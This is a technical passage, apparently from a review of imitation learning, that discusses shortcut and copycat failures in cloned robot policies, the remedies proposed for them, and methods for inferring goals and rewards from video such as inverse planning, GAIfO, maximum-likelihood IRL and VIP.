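Robots make the same mistake with visible clues. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to take a book off a shelf. The robot had to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally if not. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but more of the horizontal pulls had a white background. When every test had a white background, the robot succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, which made that book fall.

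CUPID finds the demonstrations responsible for such failures. It records 25 trial runs and marks each as a success or a failure. It then estimates how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions it took, counting this influence in the demonstration's favour when a run succeeded and against it when a run failed. After the researchers removed the demonstrations with the worst totals, many of them horizontal pulls against a white background, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%), up from 11 of 25. Another method, which compared the scenes in successful and failed runs, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

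Many current general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models, which build on a model already trained on images and text and follow written instructions. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several of them on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and then swapped the angles. The model π0 succeeded 70% of the time with the original angles but never after the swap, when in 99% of attempts it tried to do the task filmed from that angle in training.

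Researchers found the same error on a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. In training, the instruction "left" always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and "right" with a green cup and no towel. One model succeeded every time with these pairings, but when the researchers swapped them, it followed the colours instead of the instruction every time.

The training data don't fully determine whether a model takes the shortcut. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, never took it in the simulated tasks, though it succeeded in only 10% of attempts with swapped angles. The model whose image-and-text component had the best general test scores was prone to shortcuts, so a more capable component doesn't necessarily make them less likely.

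Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which trains a small classifier to predict the task from the policy's visual features while adjusting those features to make the prediction harder. This makes the instruction a more reliable indication of the task than the visual features. With swapped angles, π0's success rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcuts disappeared. On the real robot, the model that had always followed the colours succeeded in every swapped test. The method failed in one of three training runs with π0.5, a later version of π0.

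*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learns to predict the parts of the future scene that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. On a real robot with swapped cues, success rose from 29.7% to 80.2%, and shortcuts fell from 47.2% to zero. A version that used the present scene instead of the future one reached 83.3% success, so the benefit in this test came from ignoring appearance rather than from looking ahead. Kim and colleagues warn that a background can be irrelevant to one task but part of another, so ignoring it can remove useful information.

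Each remedy relies on information that raw video lacks. CUPID needs the outcomes of trial runs, task scrubbing needs a task label for each recording, and Kim and colleagues had to decide which visual changes shouldn't matter. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze, which a later section covers.

Web video may encourage such shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces them to robot datasets made of separate parts that have little variety within them and differ greatly from one another. Online tutorials often have the same structure. If one channel films only bread in a white kitchen and another only curry in a dark one, a learner can predict much of what the cook will do from the colour of the walls.

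### When the actions are guesses

All these experiments trained policies on recorded actions or on actions from simulated demonstrators, so they don't measure how bad the problem is with pseudo-labels. There is little reason to expect pseudo-labels to prevent it, because cloning minimises the same prediction error whether the labels come from a log or an inverse model. Even with perfect pseudo-labels, the brake light would still be the best predictor of braking.

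The brake light is good evidence of braking because braking turns it on, so an inverse model should use it. But the same clue can mislead a policy trained on the inverse model's labels. In Minecraft, cracks spread across a block while a player is hitting it, so an inverse model can use them to label the action as "attack". A policy that learns to attack cracked blocks would predict most of those labels correctly but might never start attacking an uncracked block. The policy that Baker and colleagues trained couldn't see future frames, but it could see earlier ones, which show the effects of earlier actions.

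Wrong action labels can also teach a learner false causes. If an inverse model relies on the dashboard's brake light to detect braking, it may label braking as coasting when the dashboard is out of shot. A policy trained on those labels could wrongly learn that drivers don't brake when the dashboard isn't visible.

Some methods also put the guesses into the policy's input. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* has no recorded joint positions for its artificial robot video, so it fills them in by copying the guessed commands, which also serve as the action labels, with a short delay. A policy that takes joint positions as input then receives an earlier label at every step, much as de Haan and colleagues' policies received the previous action. The robots still learned useful skills, but a policy could lower its prediction error by relying on the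 copied labels instead of the scene.

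## Why does a learner repeat the previous action?

Even without a brake light on the dashboard, a policy can infer what the driver was just doing from two successive views of the road. If nothing has moved between them, the driver was probably holding the brake. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the resulting error the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The policy infers the demonstrator's previous action and repeats it instead of responding to the scene.

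Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording of 100 steps begins with the driver already braking. The driver brakes for 60 steps, the light turns green, and the driver presses the throttle for the remaining 40. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets only step 61 wrong. But when the policy drives, the previous action is its own. It starts with the brake on, so it keeps braking, and the car never moves even after the light turns green.

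Another policy might respond to the light but misread it at two steps out of 100. It would set off with at most a brief hesitation, but its accuracy is only 98%, so training favors the policy that repeats the previous action.

### When copying works in training

Wen and colleagues expect a learner to repeat the previous action when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from what it observes. Driving and walking produce correlated actions because people rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next.

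A learner can recover the previous action even when it is left out of the input. De Haan and colleagues supplied the previous action on purpose, but Wen and colleagues gave their policies only two successive readings of a simulated robot's joint positions. The change between readings shows how fast each joint is moving, which is a good clue to the last command. *Aero-VPA* (2026) withheld the last velocity command from a drone's policy, and the policy used the drone's measured velocity as the shortcut instead.

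A policy that sees only one frame has little to copy, and several earlier teams found that such policies outperformed those with a longer history. But removing the history to prevent copying also removes information the driver used, such as how fast the car ahead was going.

### Predicting actions without the scene

To test for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, with no information about the scene. They did this separately for the demonstrator's actions and for those the cloned policy took when it controlled the robot. If the clone was copying its earlier actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and they were in all six simulated tasks. The prediction error for the clone's actions was about a third of that for the demonstrator's with a running cheetah, an eighth with a one-legged hopper and less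 than a thirtieth with a humanoid.

Clones that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators earned a smaller share of the demonstrators' reward. The evidence comes from only six tasks, and poor performance might itself make a clone predictable, since a robot that has fallen over and lies still is easy to predict. But the robots' behaviour suggests that copying the previous action is the better explanation. A two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it needed to bend it, and fell. Some cheetahs, like the car at the light, never started to move.

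In five of the six tasks, clones with two frames still scored higher than clones with one. A policy can therefore benefit from its history even while it copies the previous action.

### Making copying harder

Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train networks against each other. An encoder turns the observations into a summary, e, from which a decoder, F, predicts the present action, a_t. An adversary, D, is trained to predict the previous action, a_{t−1}, from the same summary, while the encoder is trained to make this difficult. A plain adversary would remove too much information, because consecutive actions are nearly always the same, and a summary with no information about the previous action would contain little about the present one.

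The researchers therefore also give the adversary the present action. The encoder and decoder minimise

L(F(e), a_t) − α L(D(e, a_t), a_{t−1}),

where L is the prediction error and α sets how much the adversary matters. If the driver is pressing the throttle now, the adversary will guess, without any help from the summary, that the driver was also pressing it a moment ago. Hiding the throttle from the summary would therefore bring no benefit. The encoder has a reason to hide only what the previous action would add, such as the fact that the driver was braking until this very step. A further term adds noise to the summary and penalises the information in it.

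The method raised the walker's reward from 592 to 1,296 and the hopper's from 293 to 1,086, while their demonstrators earned 2,428 and 1,780. It helped the humanoid only slightly. DAgger, with 1,000 queries to the demonstrator, did much better on the walker, earning 2,170. On the hopper, a version of the method without the noise term earned more than twice the ordinary clone's reward, even though its error in predicting the demonstrator was more than ten times as large. The method did not significantly improve results when the policy worked from camera images.

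Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, changed the training objective instead. They argue that training will lead the learner to copy the previous action if the demonstrator changes action at fewer steps than the best-performing policy gets wrong. In the traffic light example, the demonstrator changes action at 1% of steps, while the best-performing policy is wrong at 2%. Their method trains a small network to predict actions from past actions alone, then gives extra weight to the frames where that network fails.

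Suppose step 61 counts five times. The copycat's weighted error rises to 5/104, or 4.8%. If the policy that watches the light makes its two mistakes at ordinary steps, its error is 2/104, or 1.9%, so training now selects that policy. The method outperformed every earlier method the team tried on three simulated robots with camera images, and it also worked for simulated city driving.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of game recordings, including keys and mouse movements. Over 90% of the steps repeat the previous action. The developers halve a step's weight with each further repetition. This lowered the agent's overall accuracy on held-out recordings from 59% to 47%, but raised its accuracy on steps where the action changed from 12% to 39%. Success in Minecraft combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains in other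 tasks. An accuracy figure that counts every step equally can be higher for the worse agent.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) divides the policy into two networks. A memory network receives the history and learns to predict only the change in action, r_t = a_t − a_{t−1}. An action network receives the current frame and a summary, m, from the memory network. Training the action network does not alter the memory network, so this training cannot turn m into a record of the previous action.

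If braking is 0 and the throttle is 1, the action changes by 1 at step 61 of the traffic-light recording and by 0 at the other 99 steps. The memory network could be right 99% of the time by always predicting 0. But a summary that only predicts "no change" doesn't need to contain the previous action, so the action network would have to use the light.

Formally, the summary should reveal as much as possible about the present action beyond what the previous action already reveals. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, I(m; a_t | a_{t−1}). For anyone who knows a_{t−1}, learning r_t is the same as learning a_t, so

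I(m; a_t | a_{t−1}) = H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m, a_{t−1}) ≥ H(r_t | a_{t−1}) − H(r_t | m),

where H measures uncertainty. The inequality holds because losing a clue cannot reduce uncertainty on average. Only H(r_t | m) depends on the memory network, so training it to predict the change raises the lower bound. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the removal of all information about the previous action. Their method outperformed earlier ones, including frame weighting, on simulated driving and robot control from images.

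### Do newer policies still copy?

Early tests mostly used regression policies, which output a single best guess at the next action. Many robots now use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them in stages into a chunk of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the two types on three simulated robot-arm tasks in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*. For both the demonstrator and the policy, they measured the error in predicting each action from the previous one, then divided the demonstrator's error by the policy's. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the demonstrator's, which suggests the policy is copying its previous actions.

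The regression policies scored above 1, while the diffusion policies scored roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the demonstrator's level. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. But the ratio measures how predictable a policy's actions are, which is only indirect evidence of what the policy relies on. Diffusion policies draw their actions partly at random, and this alone would lower the ratio.

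Their remedy, past-token prediction, does nearly the opposite of the adversary. It trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it has to retain the past ones. On four real tasks that need memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies trained this way succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without history averaged 15%, and policies with ordinary history scored close to zero on three of the four tasks.

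Both remedies can work because past actions are useful in some tasks and misleading in others. For example, a robot's past movements can show how many scoops it has moved, but a driver's past braking doesn't show whether the light is still red.

### Histories that no demonstration contains

In *BPP* (Big Picture Policies), Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to recordings that cover too few of the possible histories. If just two things could happen at each step, there would be over a thousand histories of ten steps and over a million of twenty. Skilled demonstrators also make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few histories in which something has gone wrong. The stuck car fits this account, because no driver in the recordings sat braking for a minute in front of a green light.

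In one of their tests, a simulated robot had to enter the password 1112134 on buttons whose positions changed in every run. The robot needed to remember how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers checked how well a simple classifier could read this number from the policy's internal features. Between demonstrations and the policy's own attempts, the classifier's error grew 7.2-fold for a policy trained to predict chunks of 10 actions, and 2.9-fold for one trained to predict chunks of 50.

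Longer chunks also raised the success rate considerably. They still helped when the robot carried out only 10 actions before observing again, so part of the benefit came from what the policy learned during training.

The traffic-light recording suggests one reason why predicting many steps at once could discourage copying. If a policy predicts one step at a time, copying the previous action is wrong only once in 100 predictions. If each prediction covers 50 steps, copying is wrong somewhere in half of them, because every chunk that begins between steps 12 and 61 contains the switch to the throttle. Longer predictions should help most when the change is foreseeable, like the next button in a password, and less at a red light, where the policy can't tell exactly when the light will turn green.

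Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is what it needed to remember. Accuracy improved on held-out demonstrations but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own attempts, and success at the task fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The extra training presumably strengthened cues that matched the count only when the policy made no mistakes. This is strong evidence that training a policy to remember can make it perform worse, but it comes from one simulated task and does not prove that coverage was the cause.

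An experiment that varied the amount of data supports the coverage explanation more directly. A real robot had to replace one mug with another. As the researchers added demonstrations, the learner given ordinary history at first did worse, but with enough demonstrations it matched the researchers' own method.

That method reduces the number of different histories. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, detects important events, such as a drawer opening. The policy receives only the current frame and the frames that show those events. Its record of the past is therefore much the same whether the robot has missed the sugar three times or not at all.

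| Real-robot task | Present frame only | Ordinary history | Past-token prediction | Selected events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in a set of drawers | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Replace a mug | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

Past-token prediction failed on the drawers, probably because the robot pulls away the same way whether the drawer was empty or its grasp slipped, so it can't tell which happened by remembering the movement. With ordinary history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper. It was replaying a whole sequence from the demonstrations, which is a broader fault than repeating the last action.

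### How often does ordinary history fail?

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues reported in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (June 2026) that simply giving a policy more history often works. They trained nearly 200 policies, mostly on five simulated tasks, with half the usual amount of data, the usual amount, or double. Longer histories did no harm on a simple lifting task. On two harder tasks, they lowered success when data were scarce, but the drop shrank with more data.

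The type of network also mattered. The design that Torne and colleagues used performed badly in these tests, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism. A learner given ordinary history even succeeded on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations, though with a different robot and setting.

When policies with long histories failed, they usually failed at handling the object. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the centre and then return it to its starting place. The policies that managed the pushing usually chose the right place, so they had retained where the block started. Copying the previous action could still have spoiled the pushing, as it did the walker's step. Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

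Their results also complicate the case for past-token prediction. All their ordinary policies already predicted past actions, and some still failed. Torne and colleagues first trained the part of the network that processes images on short histories, then kept it fixed to save computing time. Agarwal and colleagues found that this step helped on some tasks, but Mark and colleagues found that it did harm.

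### Changing the past while the present stays the same

Success rates and predictability scores give only indirect evidence of how a policy uses its history. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) describes a direct intervention. A simulated robot takes a block from a tray and must later put it back. The researchers create two histories in which the block comes from different trays, but both end with exactly the same input, showing both trays empty. The robot can then identify the right tray only from memory.

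The tested policy, Mem-0, had completed this task in all 20 ordinary runs. In the audit, switching the memory changed its action in all 64 pairs of histories. It chose the right tray 73% of the time, but it was right for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a task that involved swapping two blocks, switching the memory changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot moved towards.

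Memory did influence the robot over longer periods. When the researchers replaced Mem-0's memory partway through a run with memory from a run with the opposite target, the robot chose the wrong target in all 48 cases. On a physical two-armed robot, five of the nine completed put-back attempts ended at the wrong tray.

The policies in this audit have purpose-built memories, so ordinary cloned policies might behave differently. A direct test for copying would also work the other way round, keeping the past the same, turning the light green and checking whether the policy stops braking.

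### Copying or coverage?

The evidence that learners copy the previous action is strongest for policies that predict one step at a time from recordings in which actions seldom change. Hiding the previous action from these policies, or giving more weight to moments when the action changes, improves their performance even when it makes their predictions worse. For recent robot policies that predict long chunks of actions, poor coverage in the demonstrations explains more of the evidence, including why extra demonstrations help and why the policies replay whole sequences. Neither explanation accounts for why the type of network matters so much.

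The two explanations overlap, because having too few moments when the demonstrator changes action is itself a gap in coverage. More data of the same kind would not increase their share of the recording, but it could help a policy predict actions from the scene more accurately, until its error falls below the copycat's. This may partly explain why *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) found that scale helps in a study with over 8,300 hours of human gameplay.

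Current advice reflects both explanations. *Conditional Optimal Transport and Triangular Maps for Imitation Learning* (2026) still recommends against giving a policy its own past actions, because of the copycat problem. Gao and colleagues recommend checking data coverage, history and chunk lengths, training choices and distribution shift before blaming cloning itself.

### Copying from guessed actions

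Nobody appears to have measured copying in policies trained on pseudo-labelled video. The nearest evidence comes from the early Minecraft policy, which often did nothing in 95% or more of frames. Baker and colleagues later found that removing only runs of three or more idle frames from the training data worked slightly better than removing every idle frame. Copying would explain the policy's idleness, because a policy that keeps repeating "do nothing" stays idle. But doing nothing is also the most common human action in the game, so a policy could overuse it without relying on the past.

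Guessed labels could make the problem worse. A viewer can't tell from a video that a driver has pressed the throttle until the car begins to move. If an inverse model labels that frame "throttle" instead of an earlier one, the car is already moving in every example of acceleration. A policy trained on those labels could learn to accelerate only when the car is moving, and the car would never set off. *Game-TARS* reports a similar fault in recorded data, where small delays made the actions lag behind the frames. The movement of the mouse cursor was used to realign the two.

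Overall accuracy would barely reveal this fault. An inverse model that marks the switch three steps late in the traffic-light recording still gets 97% of the labels right. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn that studies of inverse models often report only overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare actions. Giving more weight to changes of action could even make things worse, because one wrong label in a long stretch of braking looks like two changes.

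OpenAI's contractor recordings would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one policy on the logged keys and another on guessed keys for the same gameplay, then compare how predictable each policy's actions are.

### What a copycat has not learned

The copycat at the traffic light predicts the driver's actions almost perfectly without having learned why the driver stopped. If the light had turned green at step 30, the driver would have set off then, but the copycat would still have predicted braking because its rule doesn't include the light.

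If a learner misunderstands why a driver is stopped at a red light, most of the recording won't correct the mistake, because the driver would brake the same way while waiting for a passenger. The best evidence of the reason comes when the light changes and the car sets off. A learner that overlooks that moment might conclude that the driver wants to stay stopped.

Continuing an action is sometimes right. Torne and colleagues point out that past actions can reveal the demonstrator's chosen strategy. For example, a driver who has begun to pull out around a parked van should usually finish doing so. But people also change what they do when circumstances change, even if their purpose stays the same. Someone crossing the kitchen to fetch a mug will stop if a friend hands them one, while a copycat learner will carry on to the cupboard.

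## How can a goal be inferred from what is seen?

To predict that someone will stop searching the cupboards once a friend hands them a mug, a learner has to know that they wanted a mug. One way to work this out is to take each goal the person might have and ask how likely someone with that goal would be to act as the person did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give this idea a mathematical form. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from the actions back to the goal. (Chris Baker, the lead researcher, is not the Baker of OpenAI's Minecraft project.)

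### Two goals and three steps

Suppose a narrow kitchen has mugs in a cupboard at the left end and juice in a fridge at the right end. A person starts in the middle, and the learner thinks the person is equally likely to want a mug or juice. At each step the person can go left, go right or stay put. They go left twice, then right.

The learner needs a rule that links goals to actions. Baker and colleagues assume that people usually, but not always, choose the action that gets them to their goal at the lowest cost:

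π(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a, g)).

Here Q is the negative of the expected cost of reaching goal g if the person takes action a in state s, and β is the person's degree of rationality. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and β = 1. For someone who wants a mug, going left is 1 better than staying put and 2 better than going right. The three actions have weights of e, 1 and 1/e, which give probabilities of 67% for left, 24% for staying put and 9% for right. For someone who wants juice, the probabilities of left and right are swapped.

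Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each goal by the probability of every action seen so far:

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) π(a₁ | s₁, g) … π(aₜ | sₜ, g).

A step to the left is 7.4 times as likely from someone who wants a mug as from someone who doesn't (0.665 / 0.090), so the first step left raises the probability that the person wants a mug from 50% to 88%. The second raises it to 98%, and the step back to the right lowers it to 88% again.

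These figures depend on β, which cannot be observed directly. A single step to the left would make "mug" 98% likely at β = 2, but only 73% likely at β = 0.5. A learner that overestimates how rational people are will become too confident about their goals too early.

The calculation also treats the step to the right as a slip, because it allows the person only one goal. Baker and colleagues also tested a version in which the goal can change along the way. If the person has a one-in-four chance of switching goals after each step, the probability of "mug" after the third step is 26%, so the same three steps now suggest that the goal is the fridge. Another version lets the person stop somewhere else, such as the sink, on the way to a final goal.

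### Does this match how people judge goals?

The researchers showed 16 people animations of a dot, introduced as an alien, moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Over 99 animations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the estimates from the version that lets goals change and 0.82 with those from the single-goal version.

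A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did almost as well, at 0.96, since every method gave a similar answer on most paths. The rule failed when the earlier route mattered. Some mazes had a wall with a gap that gave a shortcut to goal B. If the dot went round the wall instead, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest move suited both equally. They evidently took into account that the dot could have used the gap and didn't.

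In another experiment, the dot took detours. People were more likely to infer an intermediate stop when the detour was long, and when several paths from different starting points passed through the same place. The version with intermediate stops matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.96.

The researchers drew the paths themselves, so these correlations measure agreement with human judges, not whether anyone was right about a real person's goal. They also gave the model the list of goals, the penalty and effect of every move, and the assumption that the dot could see the whole maze. The model therefore does not account for mistaken beliefs about the maze.

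### What the missing actions cost

The kitchen calculation used the person's actions, but a video shows only where they were. The learner therefore has to consider every action that could have produced each change. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, write the probability of the next state as

P(s' | s, g) = Σ_a π(a | s, g) T(s' | s, a),

where T is again the probability that action a leads from s to s'.

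In an empty kitchen, each action always has the same effect, and no two actions share one. Only going left moves the person left, so the sum has a single term and equals π(left | s, g). The probabilities stay at 88%, 98% and 88%, so the missing labels make no difference. The mazes in the experiments worked the same way.

Now suppose two actions have the same effect. After the person's two steps to the left, a guest moves in close behind them without their noticing. The video then shows no movement whether the person chooses to stay put or tries to turn back. Adding the probabilities of those two actions gives 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 if they want a mug and 0.24 + 0.67 = 0.91 if they want juice, so the probability that they want a mug is now 95%. If the action had been recorded, that probability would have been 88% if they had tried to turn back and 98% if they had chosen to stay put.

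Effects can also be noisy. Suppose the kitchen is packed for a party. The person moves as they intend 60% of the time, and otherwise the crowd pushes them left, pushes them right or holds them still, with equal probability. The crowd makes both ends of the room slower to reach, but if the person allows for this, the differences in expected steps between their choices stay the same, and so does π. Someone who wants a mug now moves left with probability 0.6 × 0.665 + 0.4/3 = 0.53, and someone who wants juice with probability 0.19. A move to the left is therefore only 2.8 times as likely from someone who wants a mug as from someone who wants juice.

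| Probability that the person wants a mug | After moving left | After moving left again | After moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen, actions recorded or not | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| Crowded kitchen, actions recorded and matching the moves | 88% | 98% | 88% |
| Crowded kitchen, positions only | 74% | 89% | 74% |

Recorded actions remove the problem in the crowded kitchen because the crowd pushes people in the same way whatever they want, so T cancels out. Without recorded actions, a longer video still adds evidence, but more slowly. If two actions always look identical, like the two scrolling keys, more video doesn't help.

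Summing over the possible actions is safer than choosing one pseudo-label for each step, because it keeps the learner's uncertainty about the action and doesn't add a labeller's biases. But it requires a list of possible goals, a plan for each goal, and T. Researchers can supply all three for a small maze but not for the kitchens in online videos, so the methods below learn some of them from data.

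### Matching the demonstrator's states

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, do without a list of goals. Their learner practises until the changes it causes look like the demonstrator's. A classifier, D, receives a state and the next state, and training pushes its output towards 0 for the demonstrator's pairs and towards 1 for the learner's. The learner earns a reward of −log D(s, s'), which is high when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. The two networks train in turn on

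min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, s')] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, s'))],

where E_π is an average over the learner's pairs and E_E an average over the demonstrator's. Pairs also show the direction of movement, which single positions leave out.

Several policies can produce the same pairs, which Torabi and colleagues accept because they care about what the learner does to its surroundings, not which commands it uses. In simulated balancing, hopping and walking tasks, the learner performed about as well as GAIL, which had the demonstrator's actions. Learners that saw only images fell short of the demonstrator but matched an agent trained on images with the true reward, so the shortfall probably came from information missing from the images. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer* (2022) notes that this approach needs much more practice with raw video than with a short list of measurements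 such as joint angles.

The method assumes that everything the demonstrator does is worth reproducing. If people always hesitate at the cupboard, the classifier can identify a learner that doesn't hesitate, so the learner has to hesitate too.

This method also leaves no usable description of the goal. Once the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, even the best classifier can't tell them apart and outputs 1/2 for every pair, so every change earns the same reward. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, add that a classifier trained this way usually can't serve as the reward for a new task, because it depends on the policy and surroundings it was trained with.

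### Rewards that depend only on states

Zeng and colleagues look for a reward function that would still apply elsewhere. They assume that the demonstrator maximises the total reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which has much the same effect as a finite β. For any candidate reward with parameters θ, this assumption gives a policy, π_θ. The method then seeks the θ that makes the demonstrator's actions most likely, by maximising the average of

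Σ_t γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ),

where γ is a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less.

This formula contains the actions, but they drop out if the reward depends on the state alone. Let V(s) be the most reward, including the bonus, that anyone can expect from state s onwards. For the policy π_θ,

log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ) + γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(sₜ).

When the terms for successive steps are added up, each V(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the −V(sₜ₊₁) of the next step. Averaged over the demonstrator's behaviour, the whole sum becomes

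E[Σ_t γᵗ r(sₜ)] − E[V(s₀)].

Zeng and colleagues state as a lemma that fitting the reward means shrinking the gap between the reward the best policy would collect and the reward the demonstrator collected. Under a good reward function, then, nobody could have done much better than the demonstrator. Estimating the demonstrator's reward requires only the states they visited, and estimating the best policy's reward requires only the starting state.

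The lemma doesn't contradict the party example, because it concerns averages over the demonstrator's behaviour. A shove looks like a choice in a three-step clip, but the shoves average out over thousands of clips, as long as the learner practises in a kitchen with the same crowd. The method needs this practice because in each round it raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner, and lowers the reward of states that the learner visits more often.

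The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots with one demonstration each. The version whose reward depended only on states beat the version whose reward also depended on actions for the cheetah and the humanoid, and scored between 1% and 6% lower for the other three. They then used a reward function learned from a healthy four-legged "ant" to train a disabled one. The goal partly transferred to the disabled ant, which scored 188, compared with 320 for one trained on the true reward and between −1 and 156 for three earlier methods.

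Leaving actions out of the reward also leaves out effort, unless the effort visibly changes the state. If someone doesn't open a jar of jam because the lid is stiff, this method can lead to the wrong conclusion that they dislike the jam.

### Treating the end of a clip as the goal

The methods above let the learner practise in the demonstrator's environment, which is impossible with most web video. Value-implicit pre-training (VIP) learns from the video alone by assuming that the people in it are moving towards a goal. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) treats the last frame of a clip as the goal and gives every earlier frame a reward of −1. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of steps left to reach the goal.

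A policy cannot be learned this way without actions, so the researchers convert the problem into an equivalent one about values, in which actions don't appear. The conversion assumes that each action has a certain effect, as in the empty kitchen. A network φ turns each frame into a list of numbers, and training arranges these lists so that the distance between them stands for the time left:

V(o, g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

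A robot can then earn a reward at each step for reducing the distance between its camera image and a picture of the finished task. Ma and colleagues trained the network on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of daily life, with no robot data. Using its rewards, a standard planning program solved about 30% of a set of robot tasks, and about 45% with more computing time. With rewards from other image networks, extra computing time made the results worse, because the planner found ways to score well without doing the task.

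Somebody gives *VIP* a picture of the finished task, and the network estimates progress towards it. *VIP* doesn't infer what anyone in the videos wanted. The goals used in training are also arbitrary, because the method cuts clips into shorter pieces and treats the last frame of each piece as a goal.

### One video, many possible intentions

*Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) trains a network to estimate V(s, s₊, z) instead of choosing one goal per clip. This value is how often a person who starts in state s and pursues intention z is expected to reach outcome s₊, with later visits counting for less. For example, the network might estimate how likely someone in the middle of the kitchen is to pass the sink if they are going to get a mug.

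To train it, the method picks two successive frames, an outcome and an intention, each at random from the data. It then checks whether the step would have helped someone with that intention, by calculating

A = r_z(s) + γ V(s', z, z) − V(s, z, z),

where r_z(s) is 1 if s is the state that the intention aims for and 0 otherwise. If A is positive, the step brought that state closer and gets a weight of α. If A is negative, it gets only 1 − α. With α = 0.9, a step to the left would count nine times as much when the network learns about getting a mug as when it learns about getting juice. One clip can therefore teach the network about many goals, including goals that the person in it never had.

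The method assumes that a step which helps with a goal is one that someone with that goal would take. This works if actions have certain effects. In the crowded kitchen, the network would treat a lucky shove to the left as something that people who want a mug can bring about, so it would overestimate their chances of getting one. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the method is optimistic in this way but report that this caused little trouble in their experiments, which included YouTube videos of Atari games and videos of agents with different bodies.

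The network supplies useful features for later reinforcement learning, which still needs a reward from elsewhere. It represents what would happen if a person wanted a mug, but does not estimate whether the person actually wanted one. Inverse planning would need a further step that compares the intentions to find which one best explains the whole clip.

### Why later frames are not always better

*VIP* treats frames nearer the end of a video as worth more. This rule is convenient because every video already has its frames in order. *TimeRewarder* and *VLD*, two methods from late 2025, also learn from the time between frames. But *VIP*'s rule assigns the wrong values to several ordinary kinds of behaviour.

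Hesitation is the simplest case. Suppose one person opens a microwave in 20 frames, and another does the same but pauses for 30 frames with a hand on the handle. Without discounting, the first frame has a value of −20 in one clip and −50 in the other, though the two frames look alike. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, point out that a pause lowers the value of every frame before it. More video doesn't cancel this error, because pauses only add time. If people tend to pause before a delicate step, the frames leading up to it will seem further from the goal than they are.

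A detour causes a different error. If someone making tea fills the kettle, lets the cat out and then returns to the kettle, the rule scores the frames at the back door as closer to a cup of tea than the frames of filling the kettle, because they come later. A robot could then earn a reward for going to the door. An inverse planner that allows intermediate stops could treat the door as a separate errand, especially if it also has videos of other people making tea without going there.

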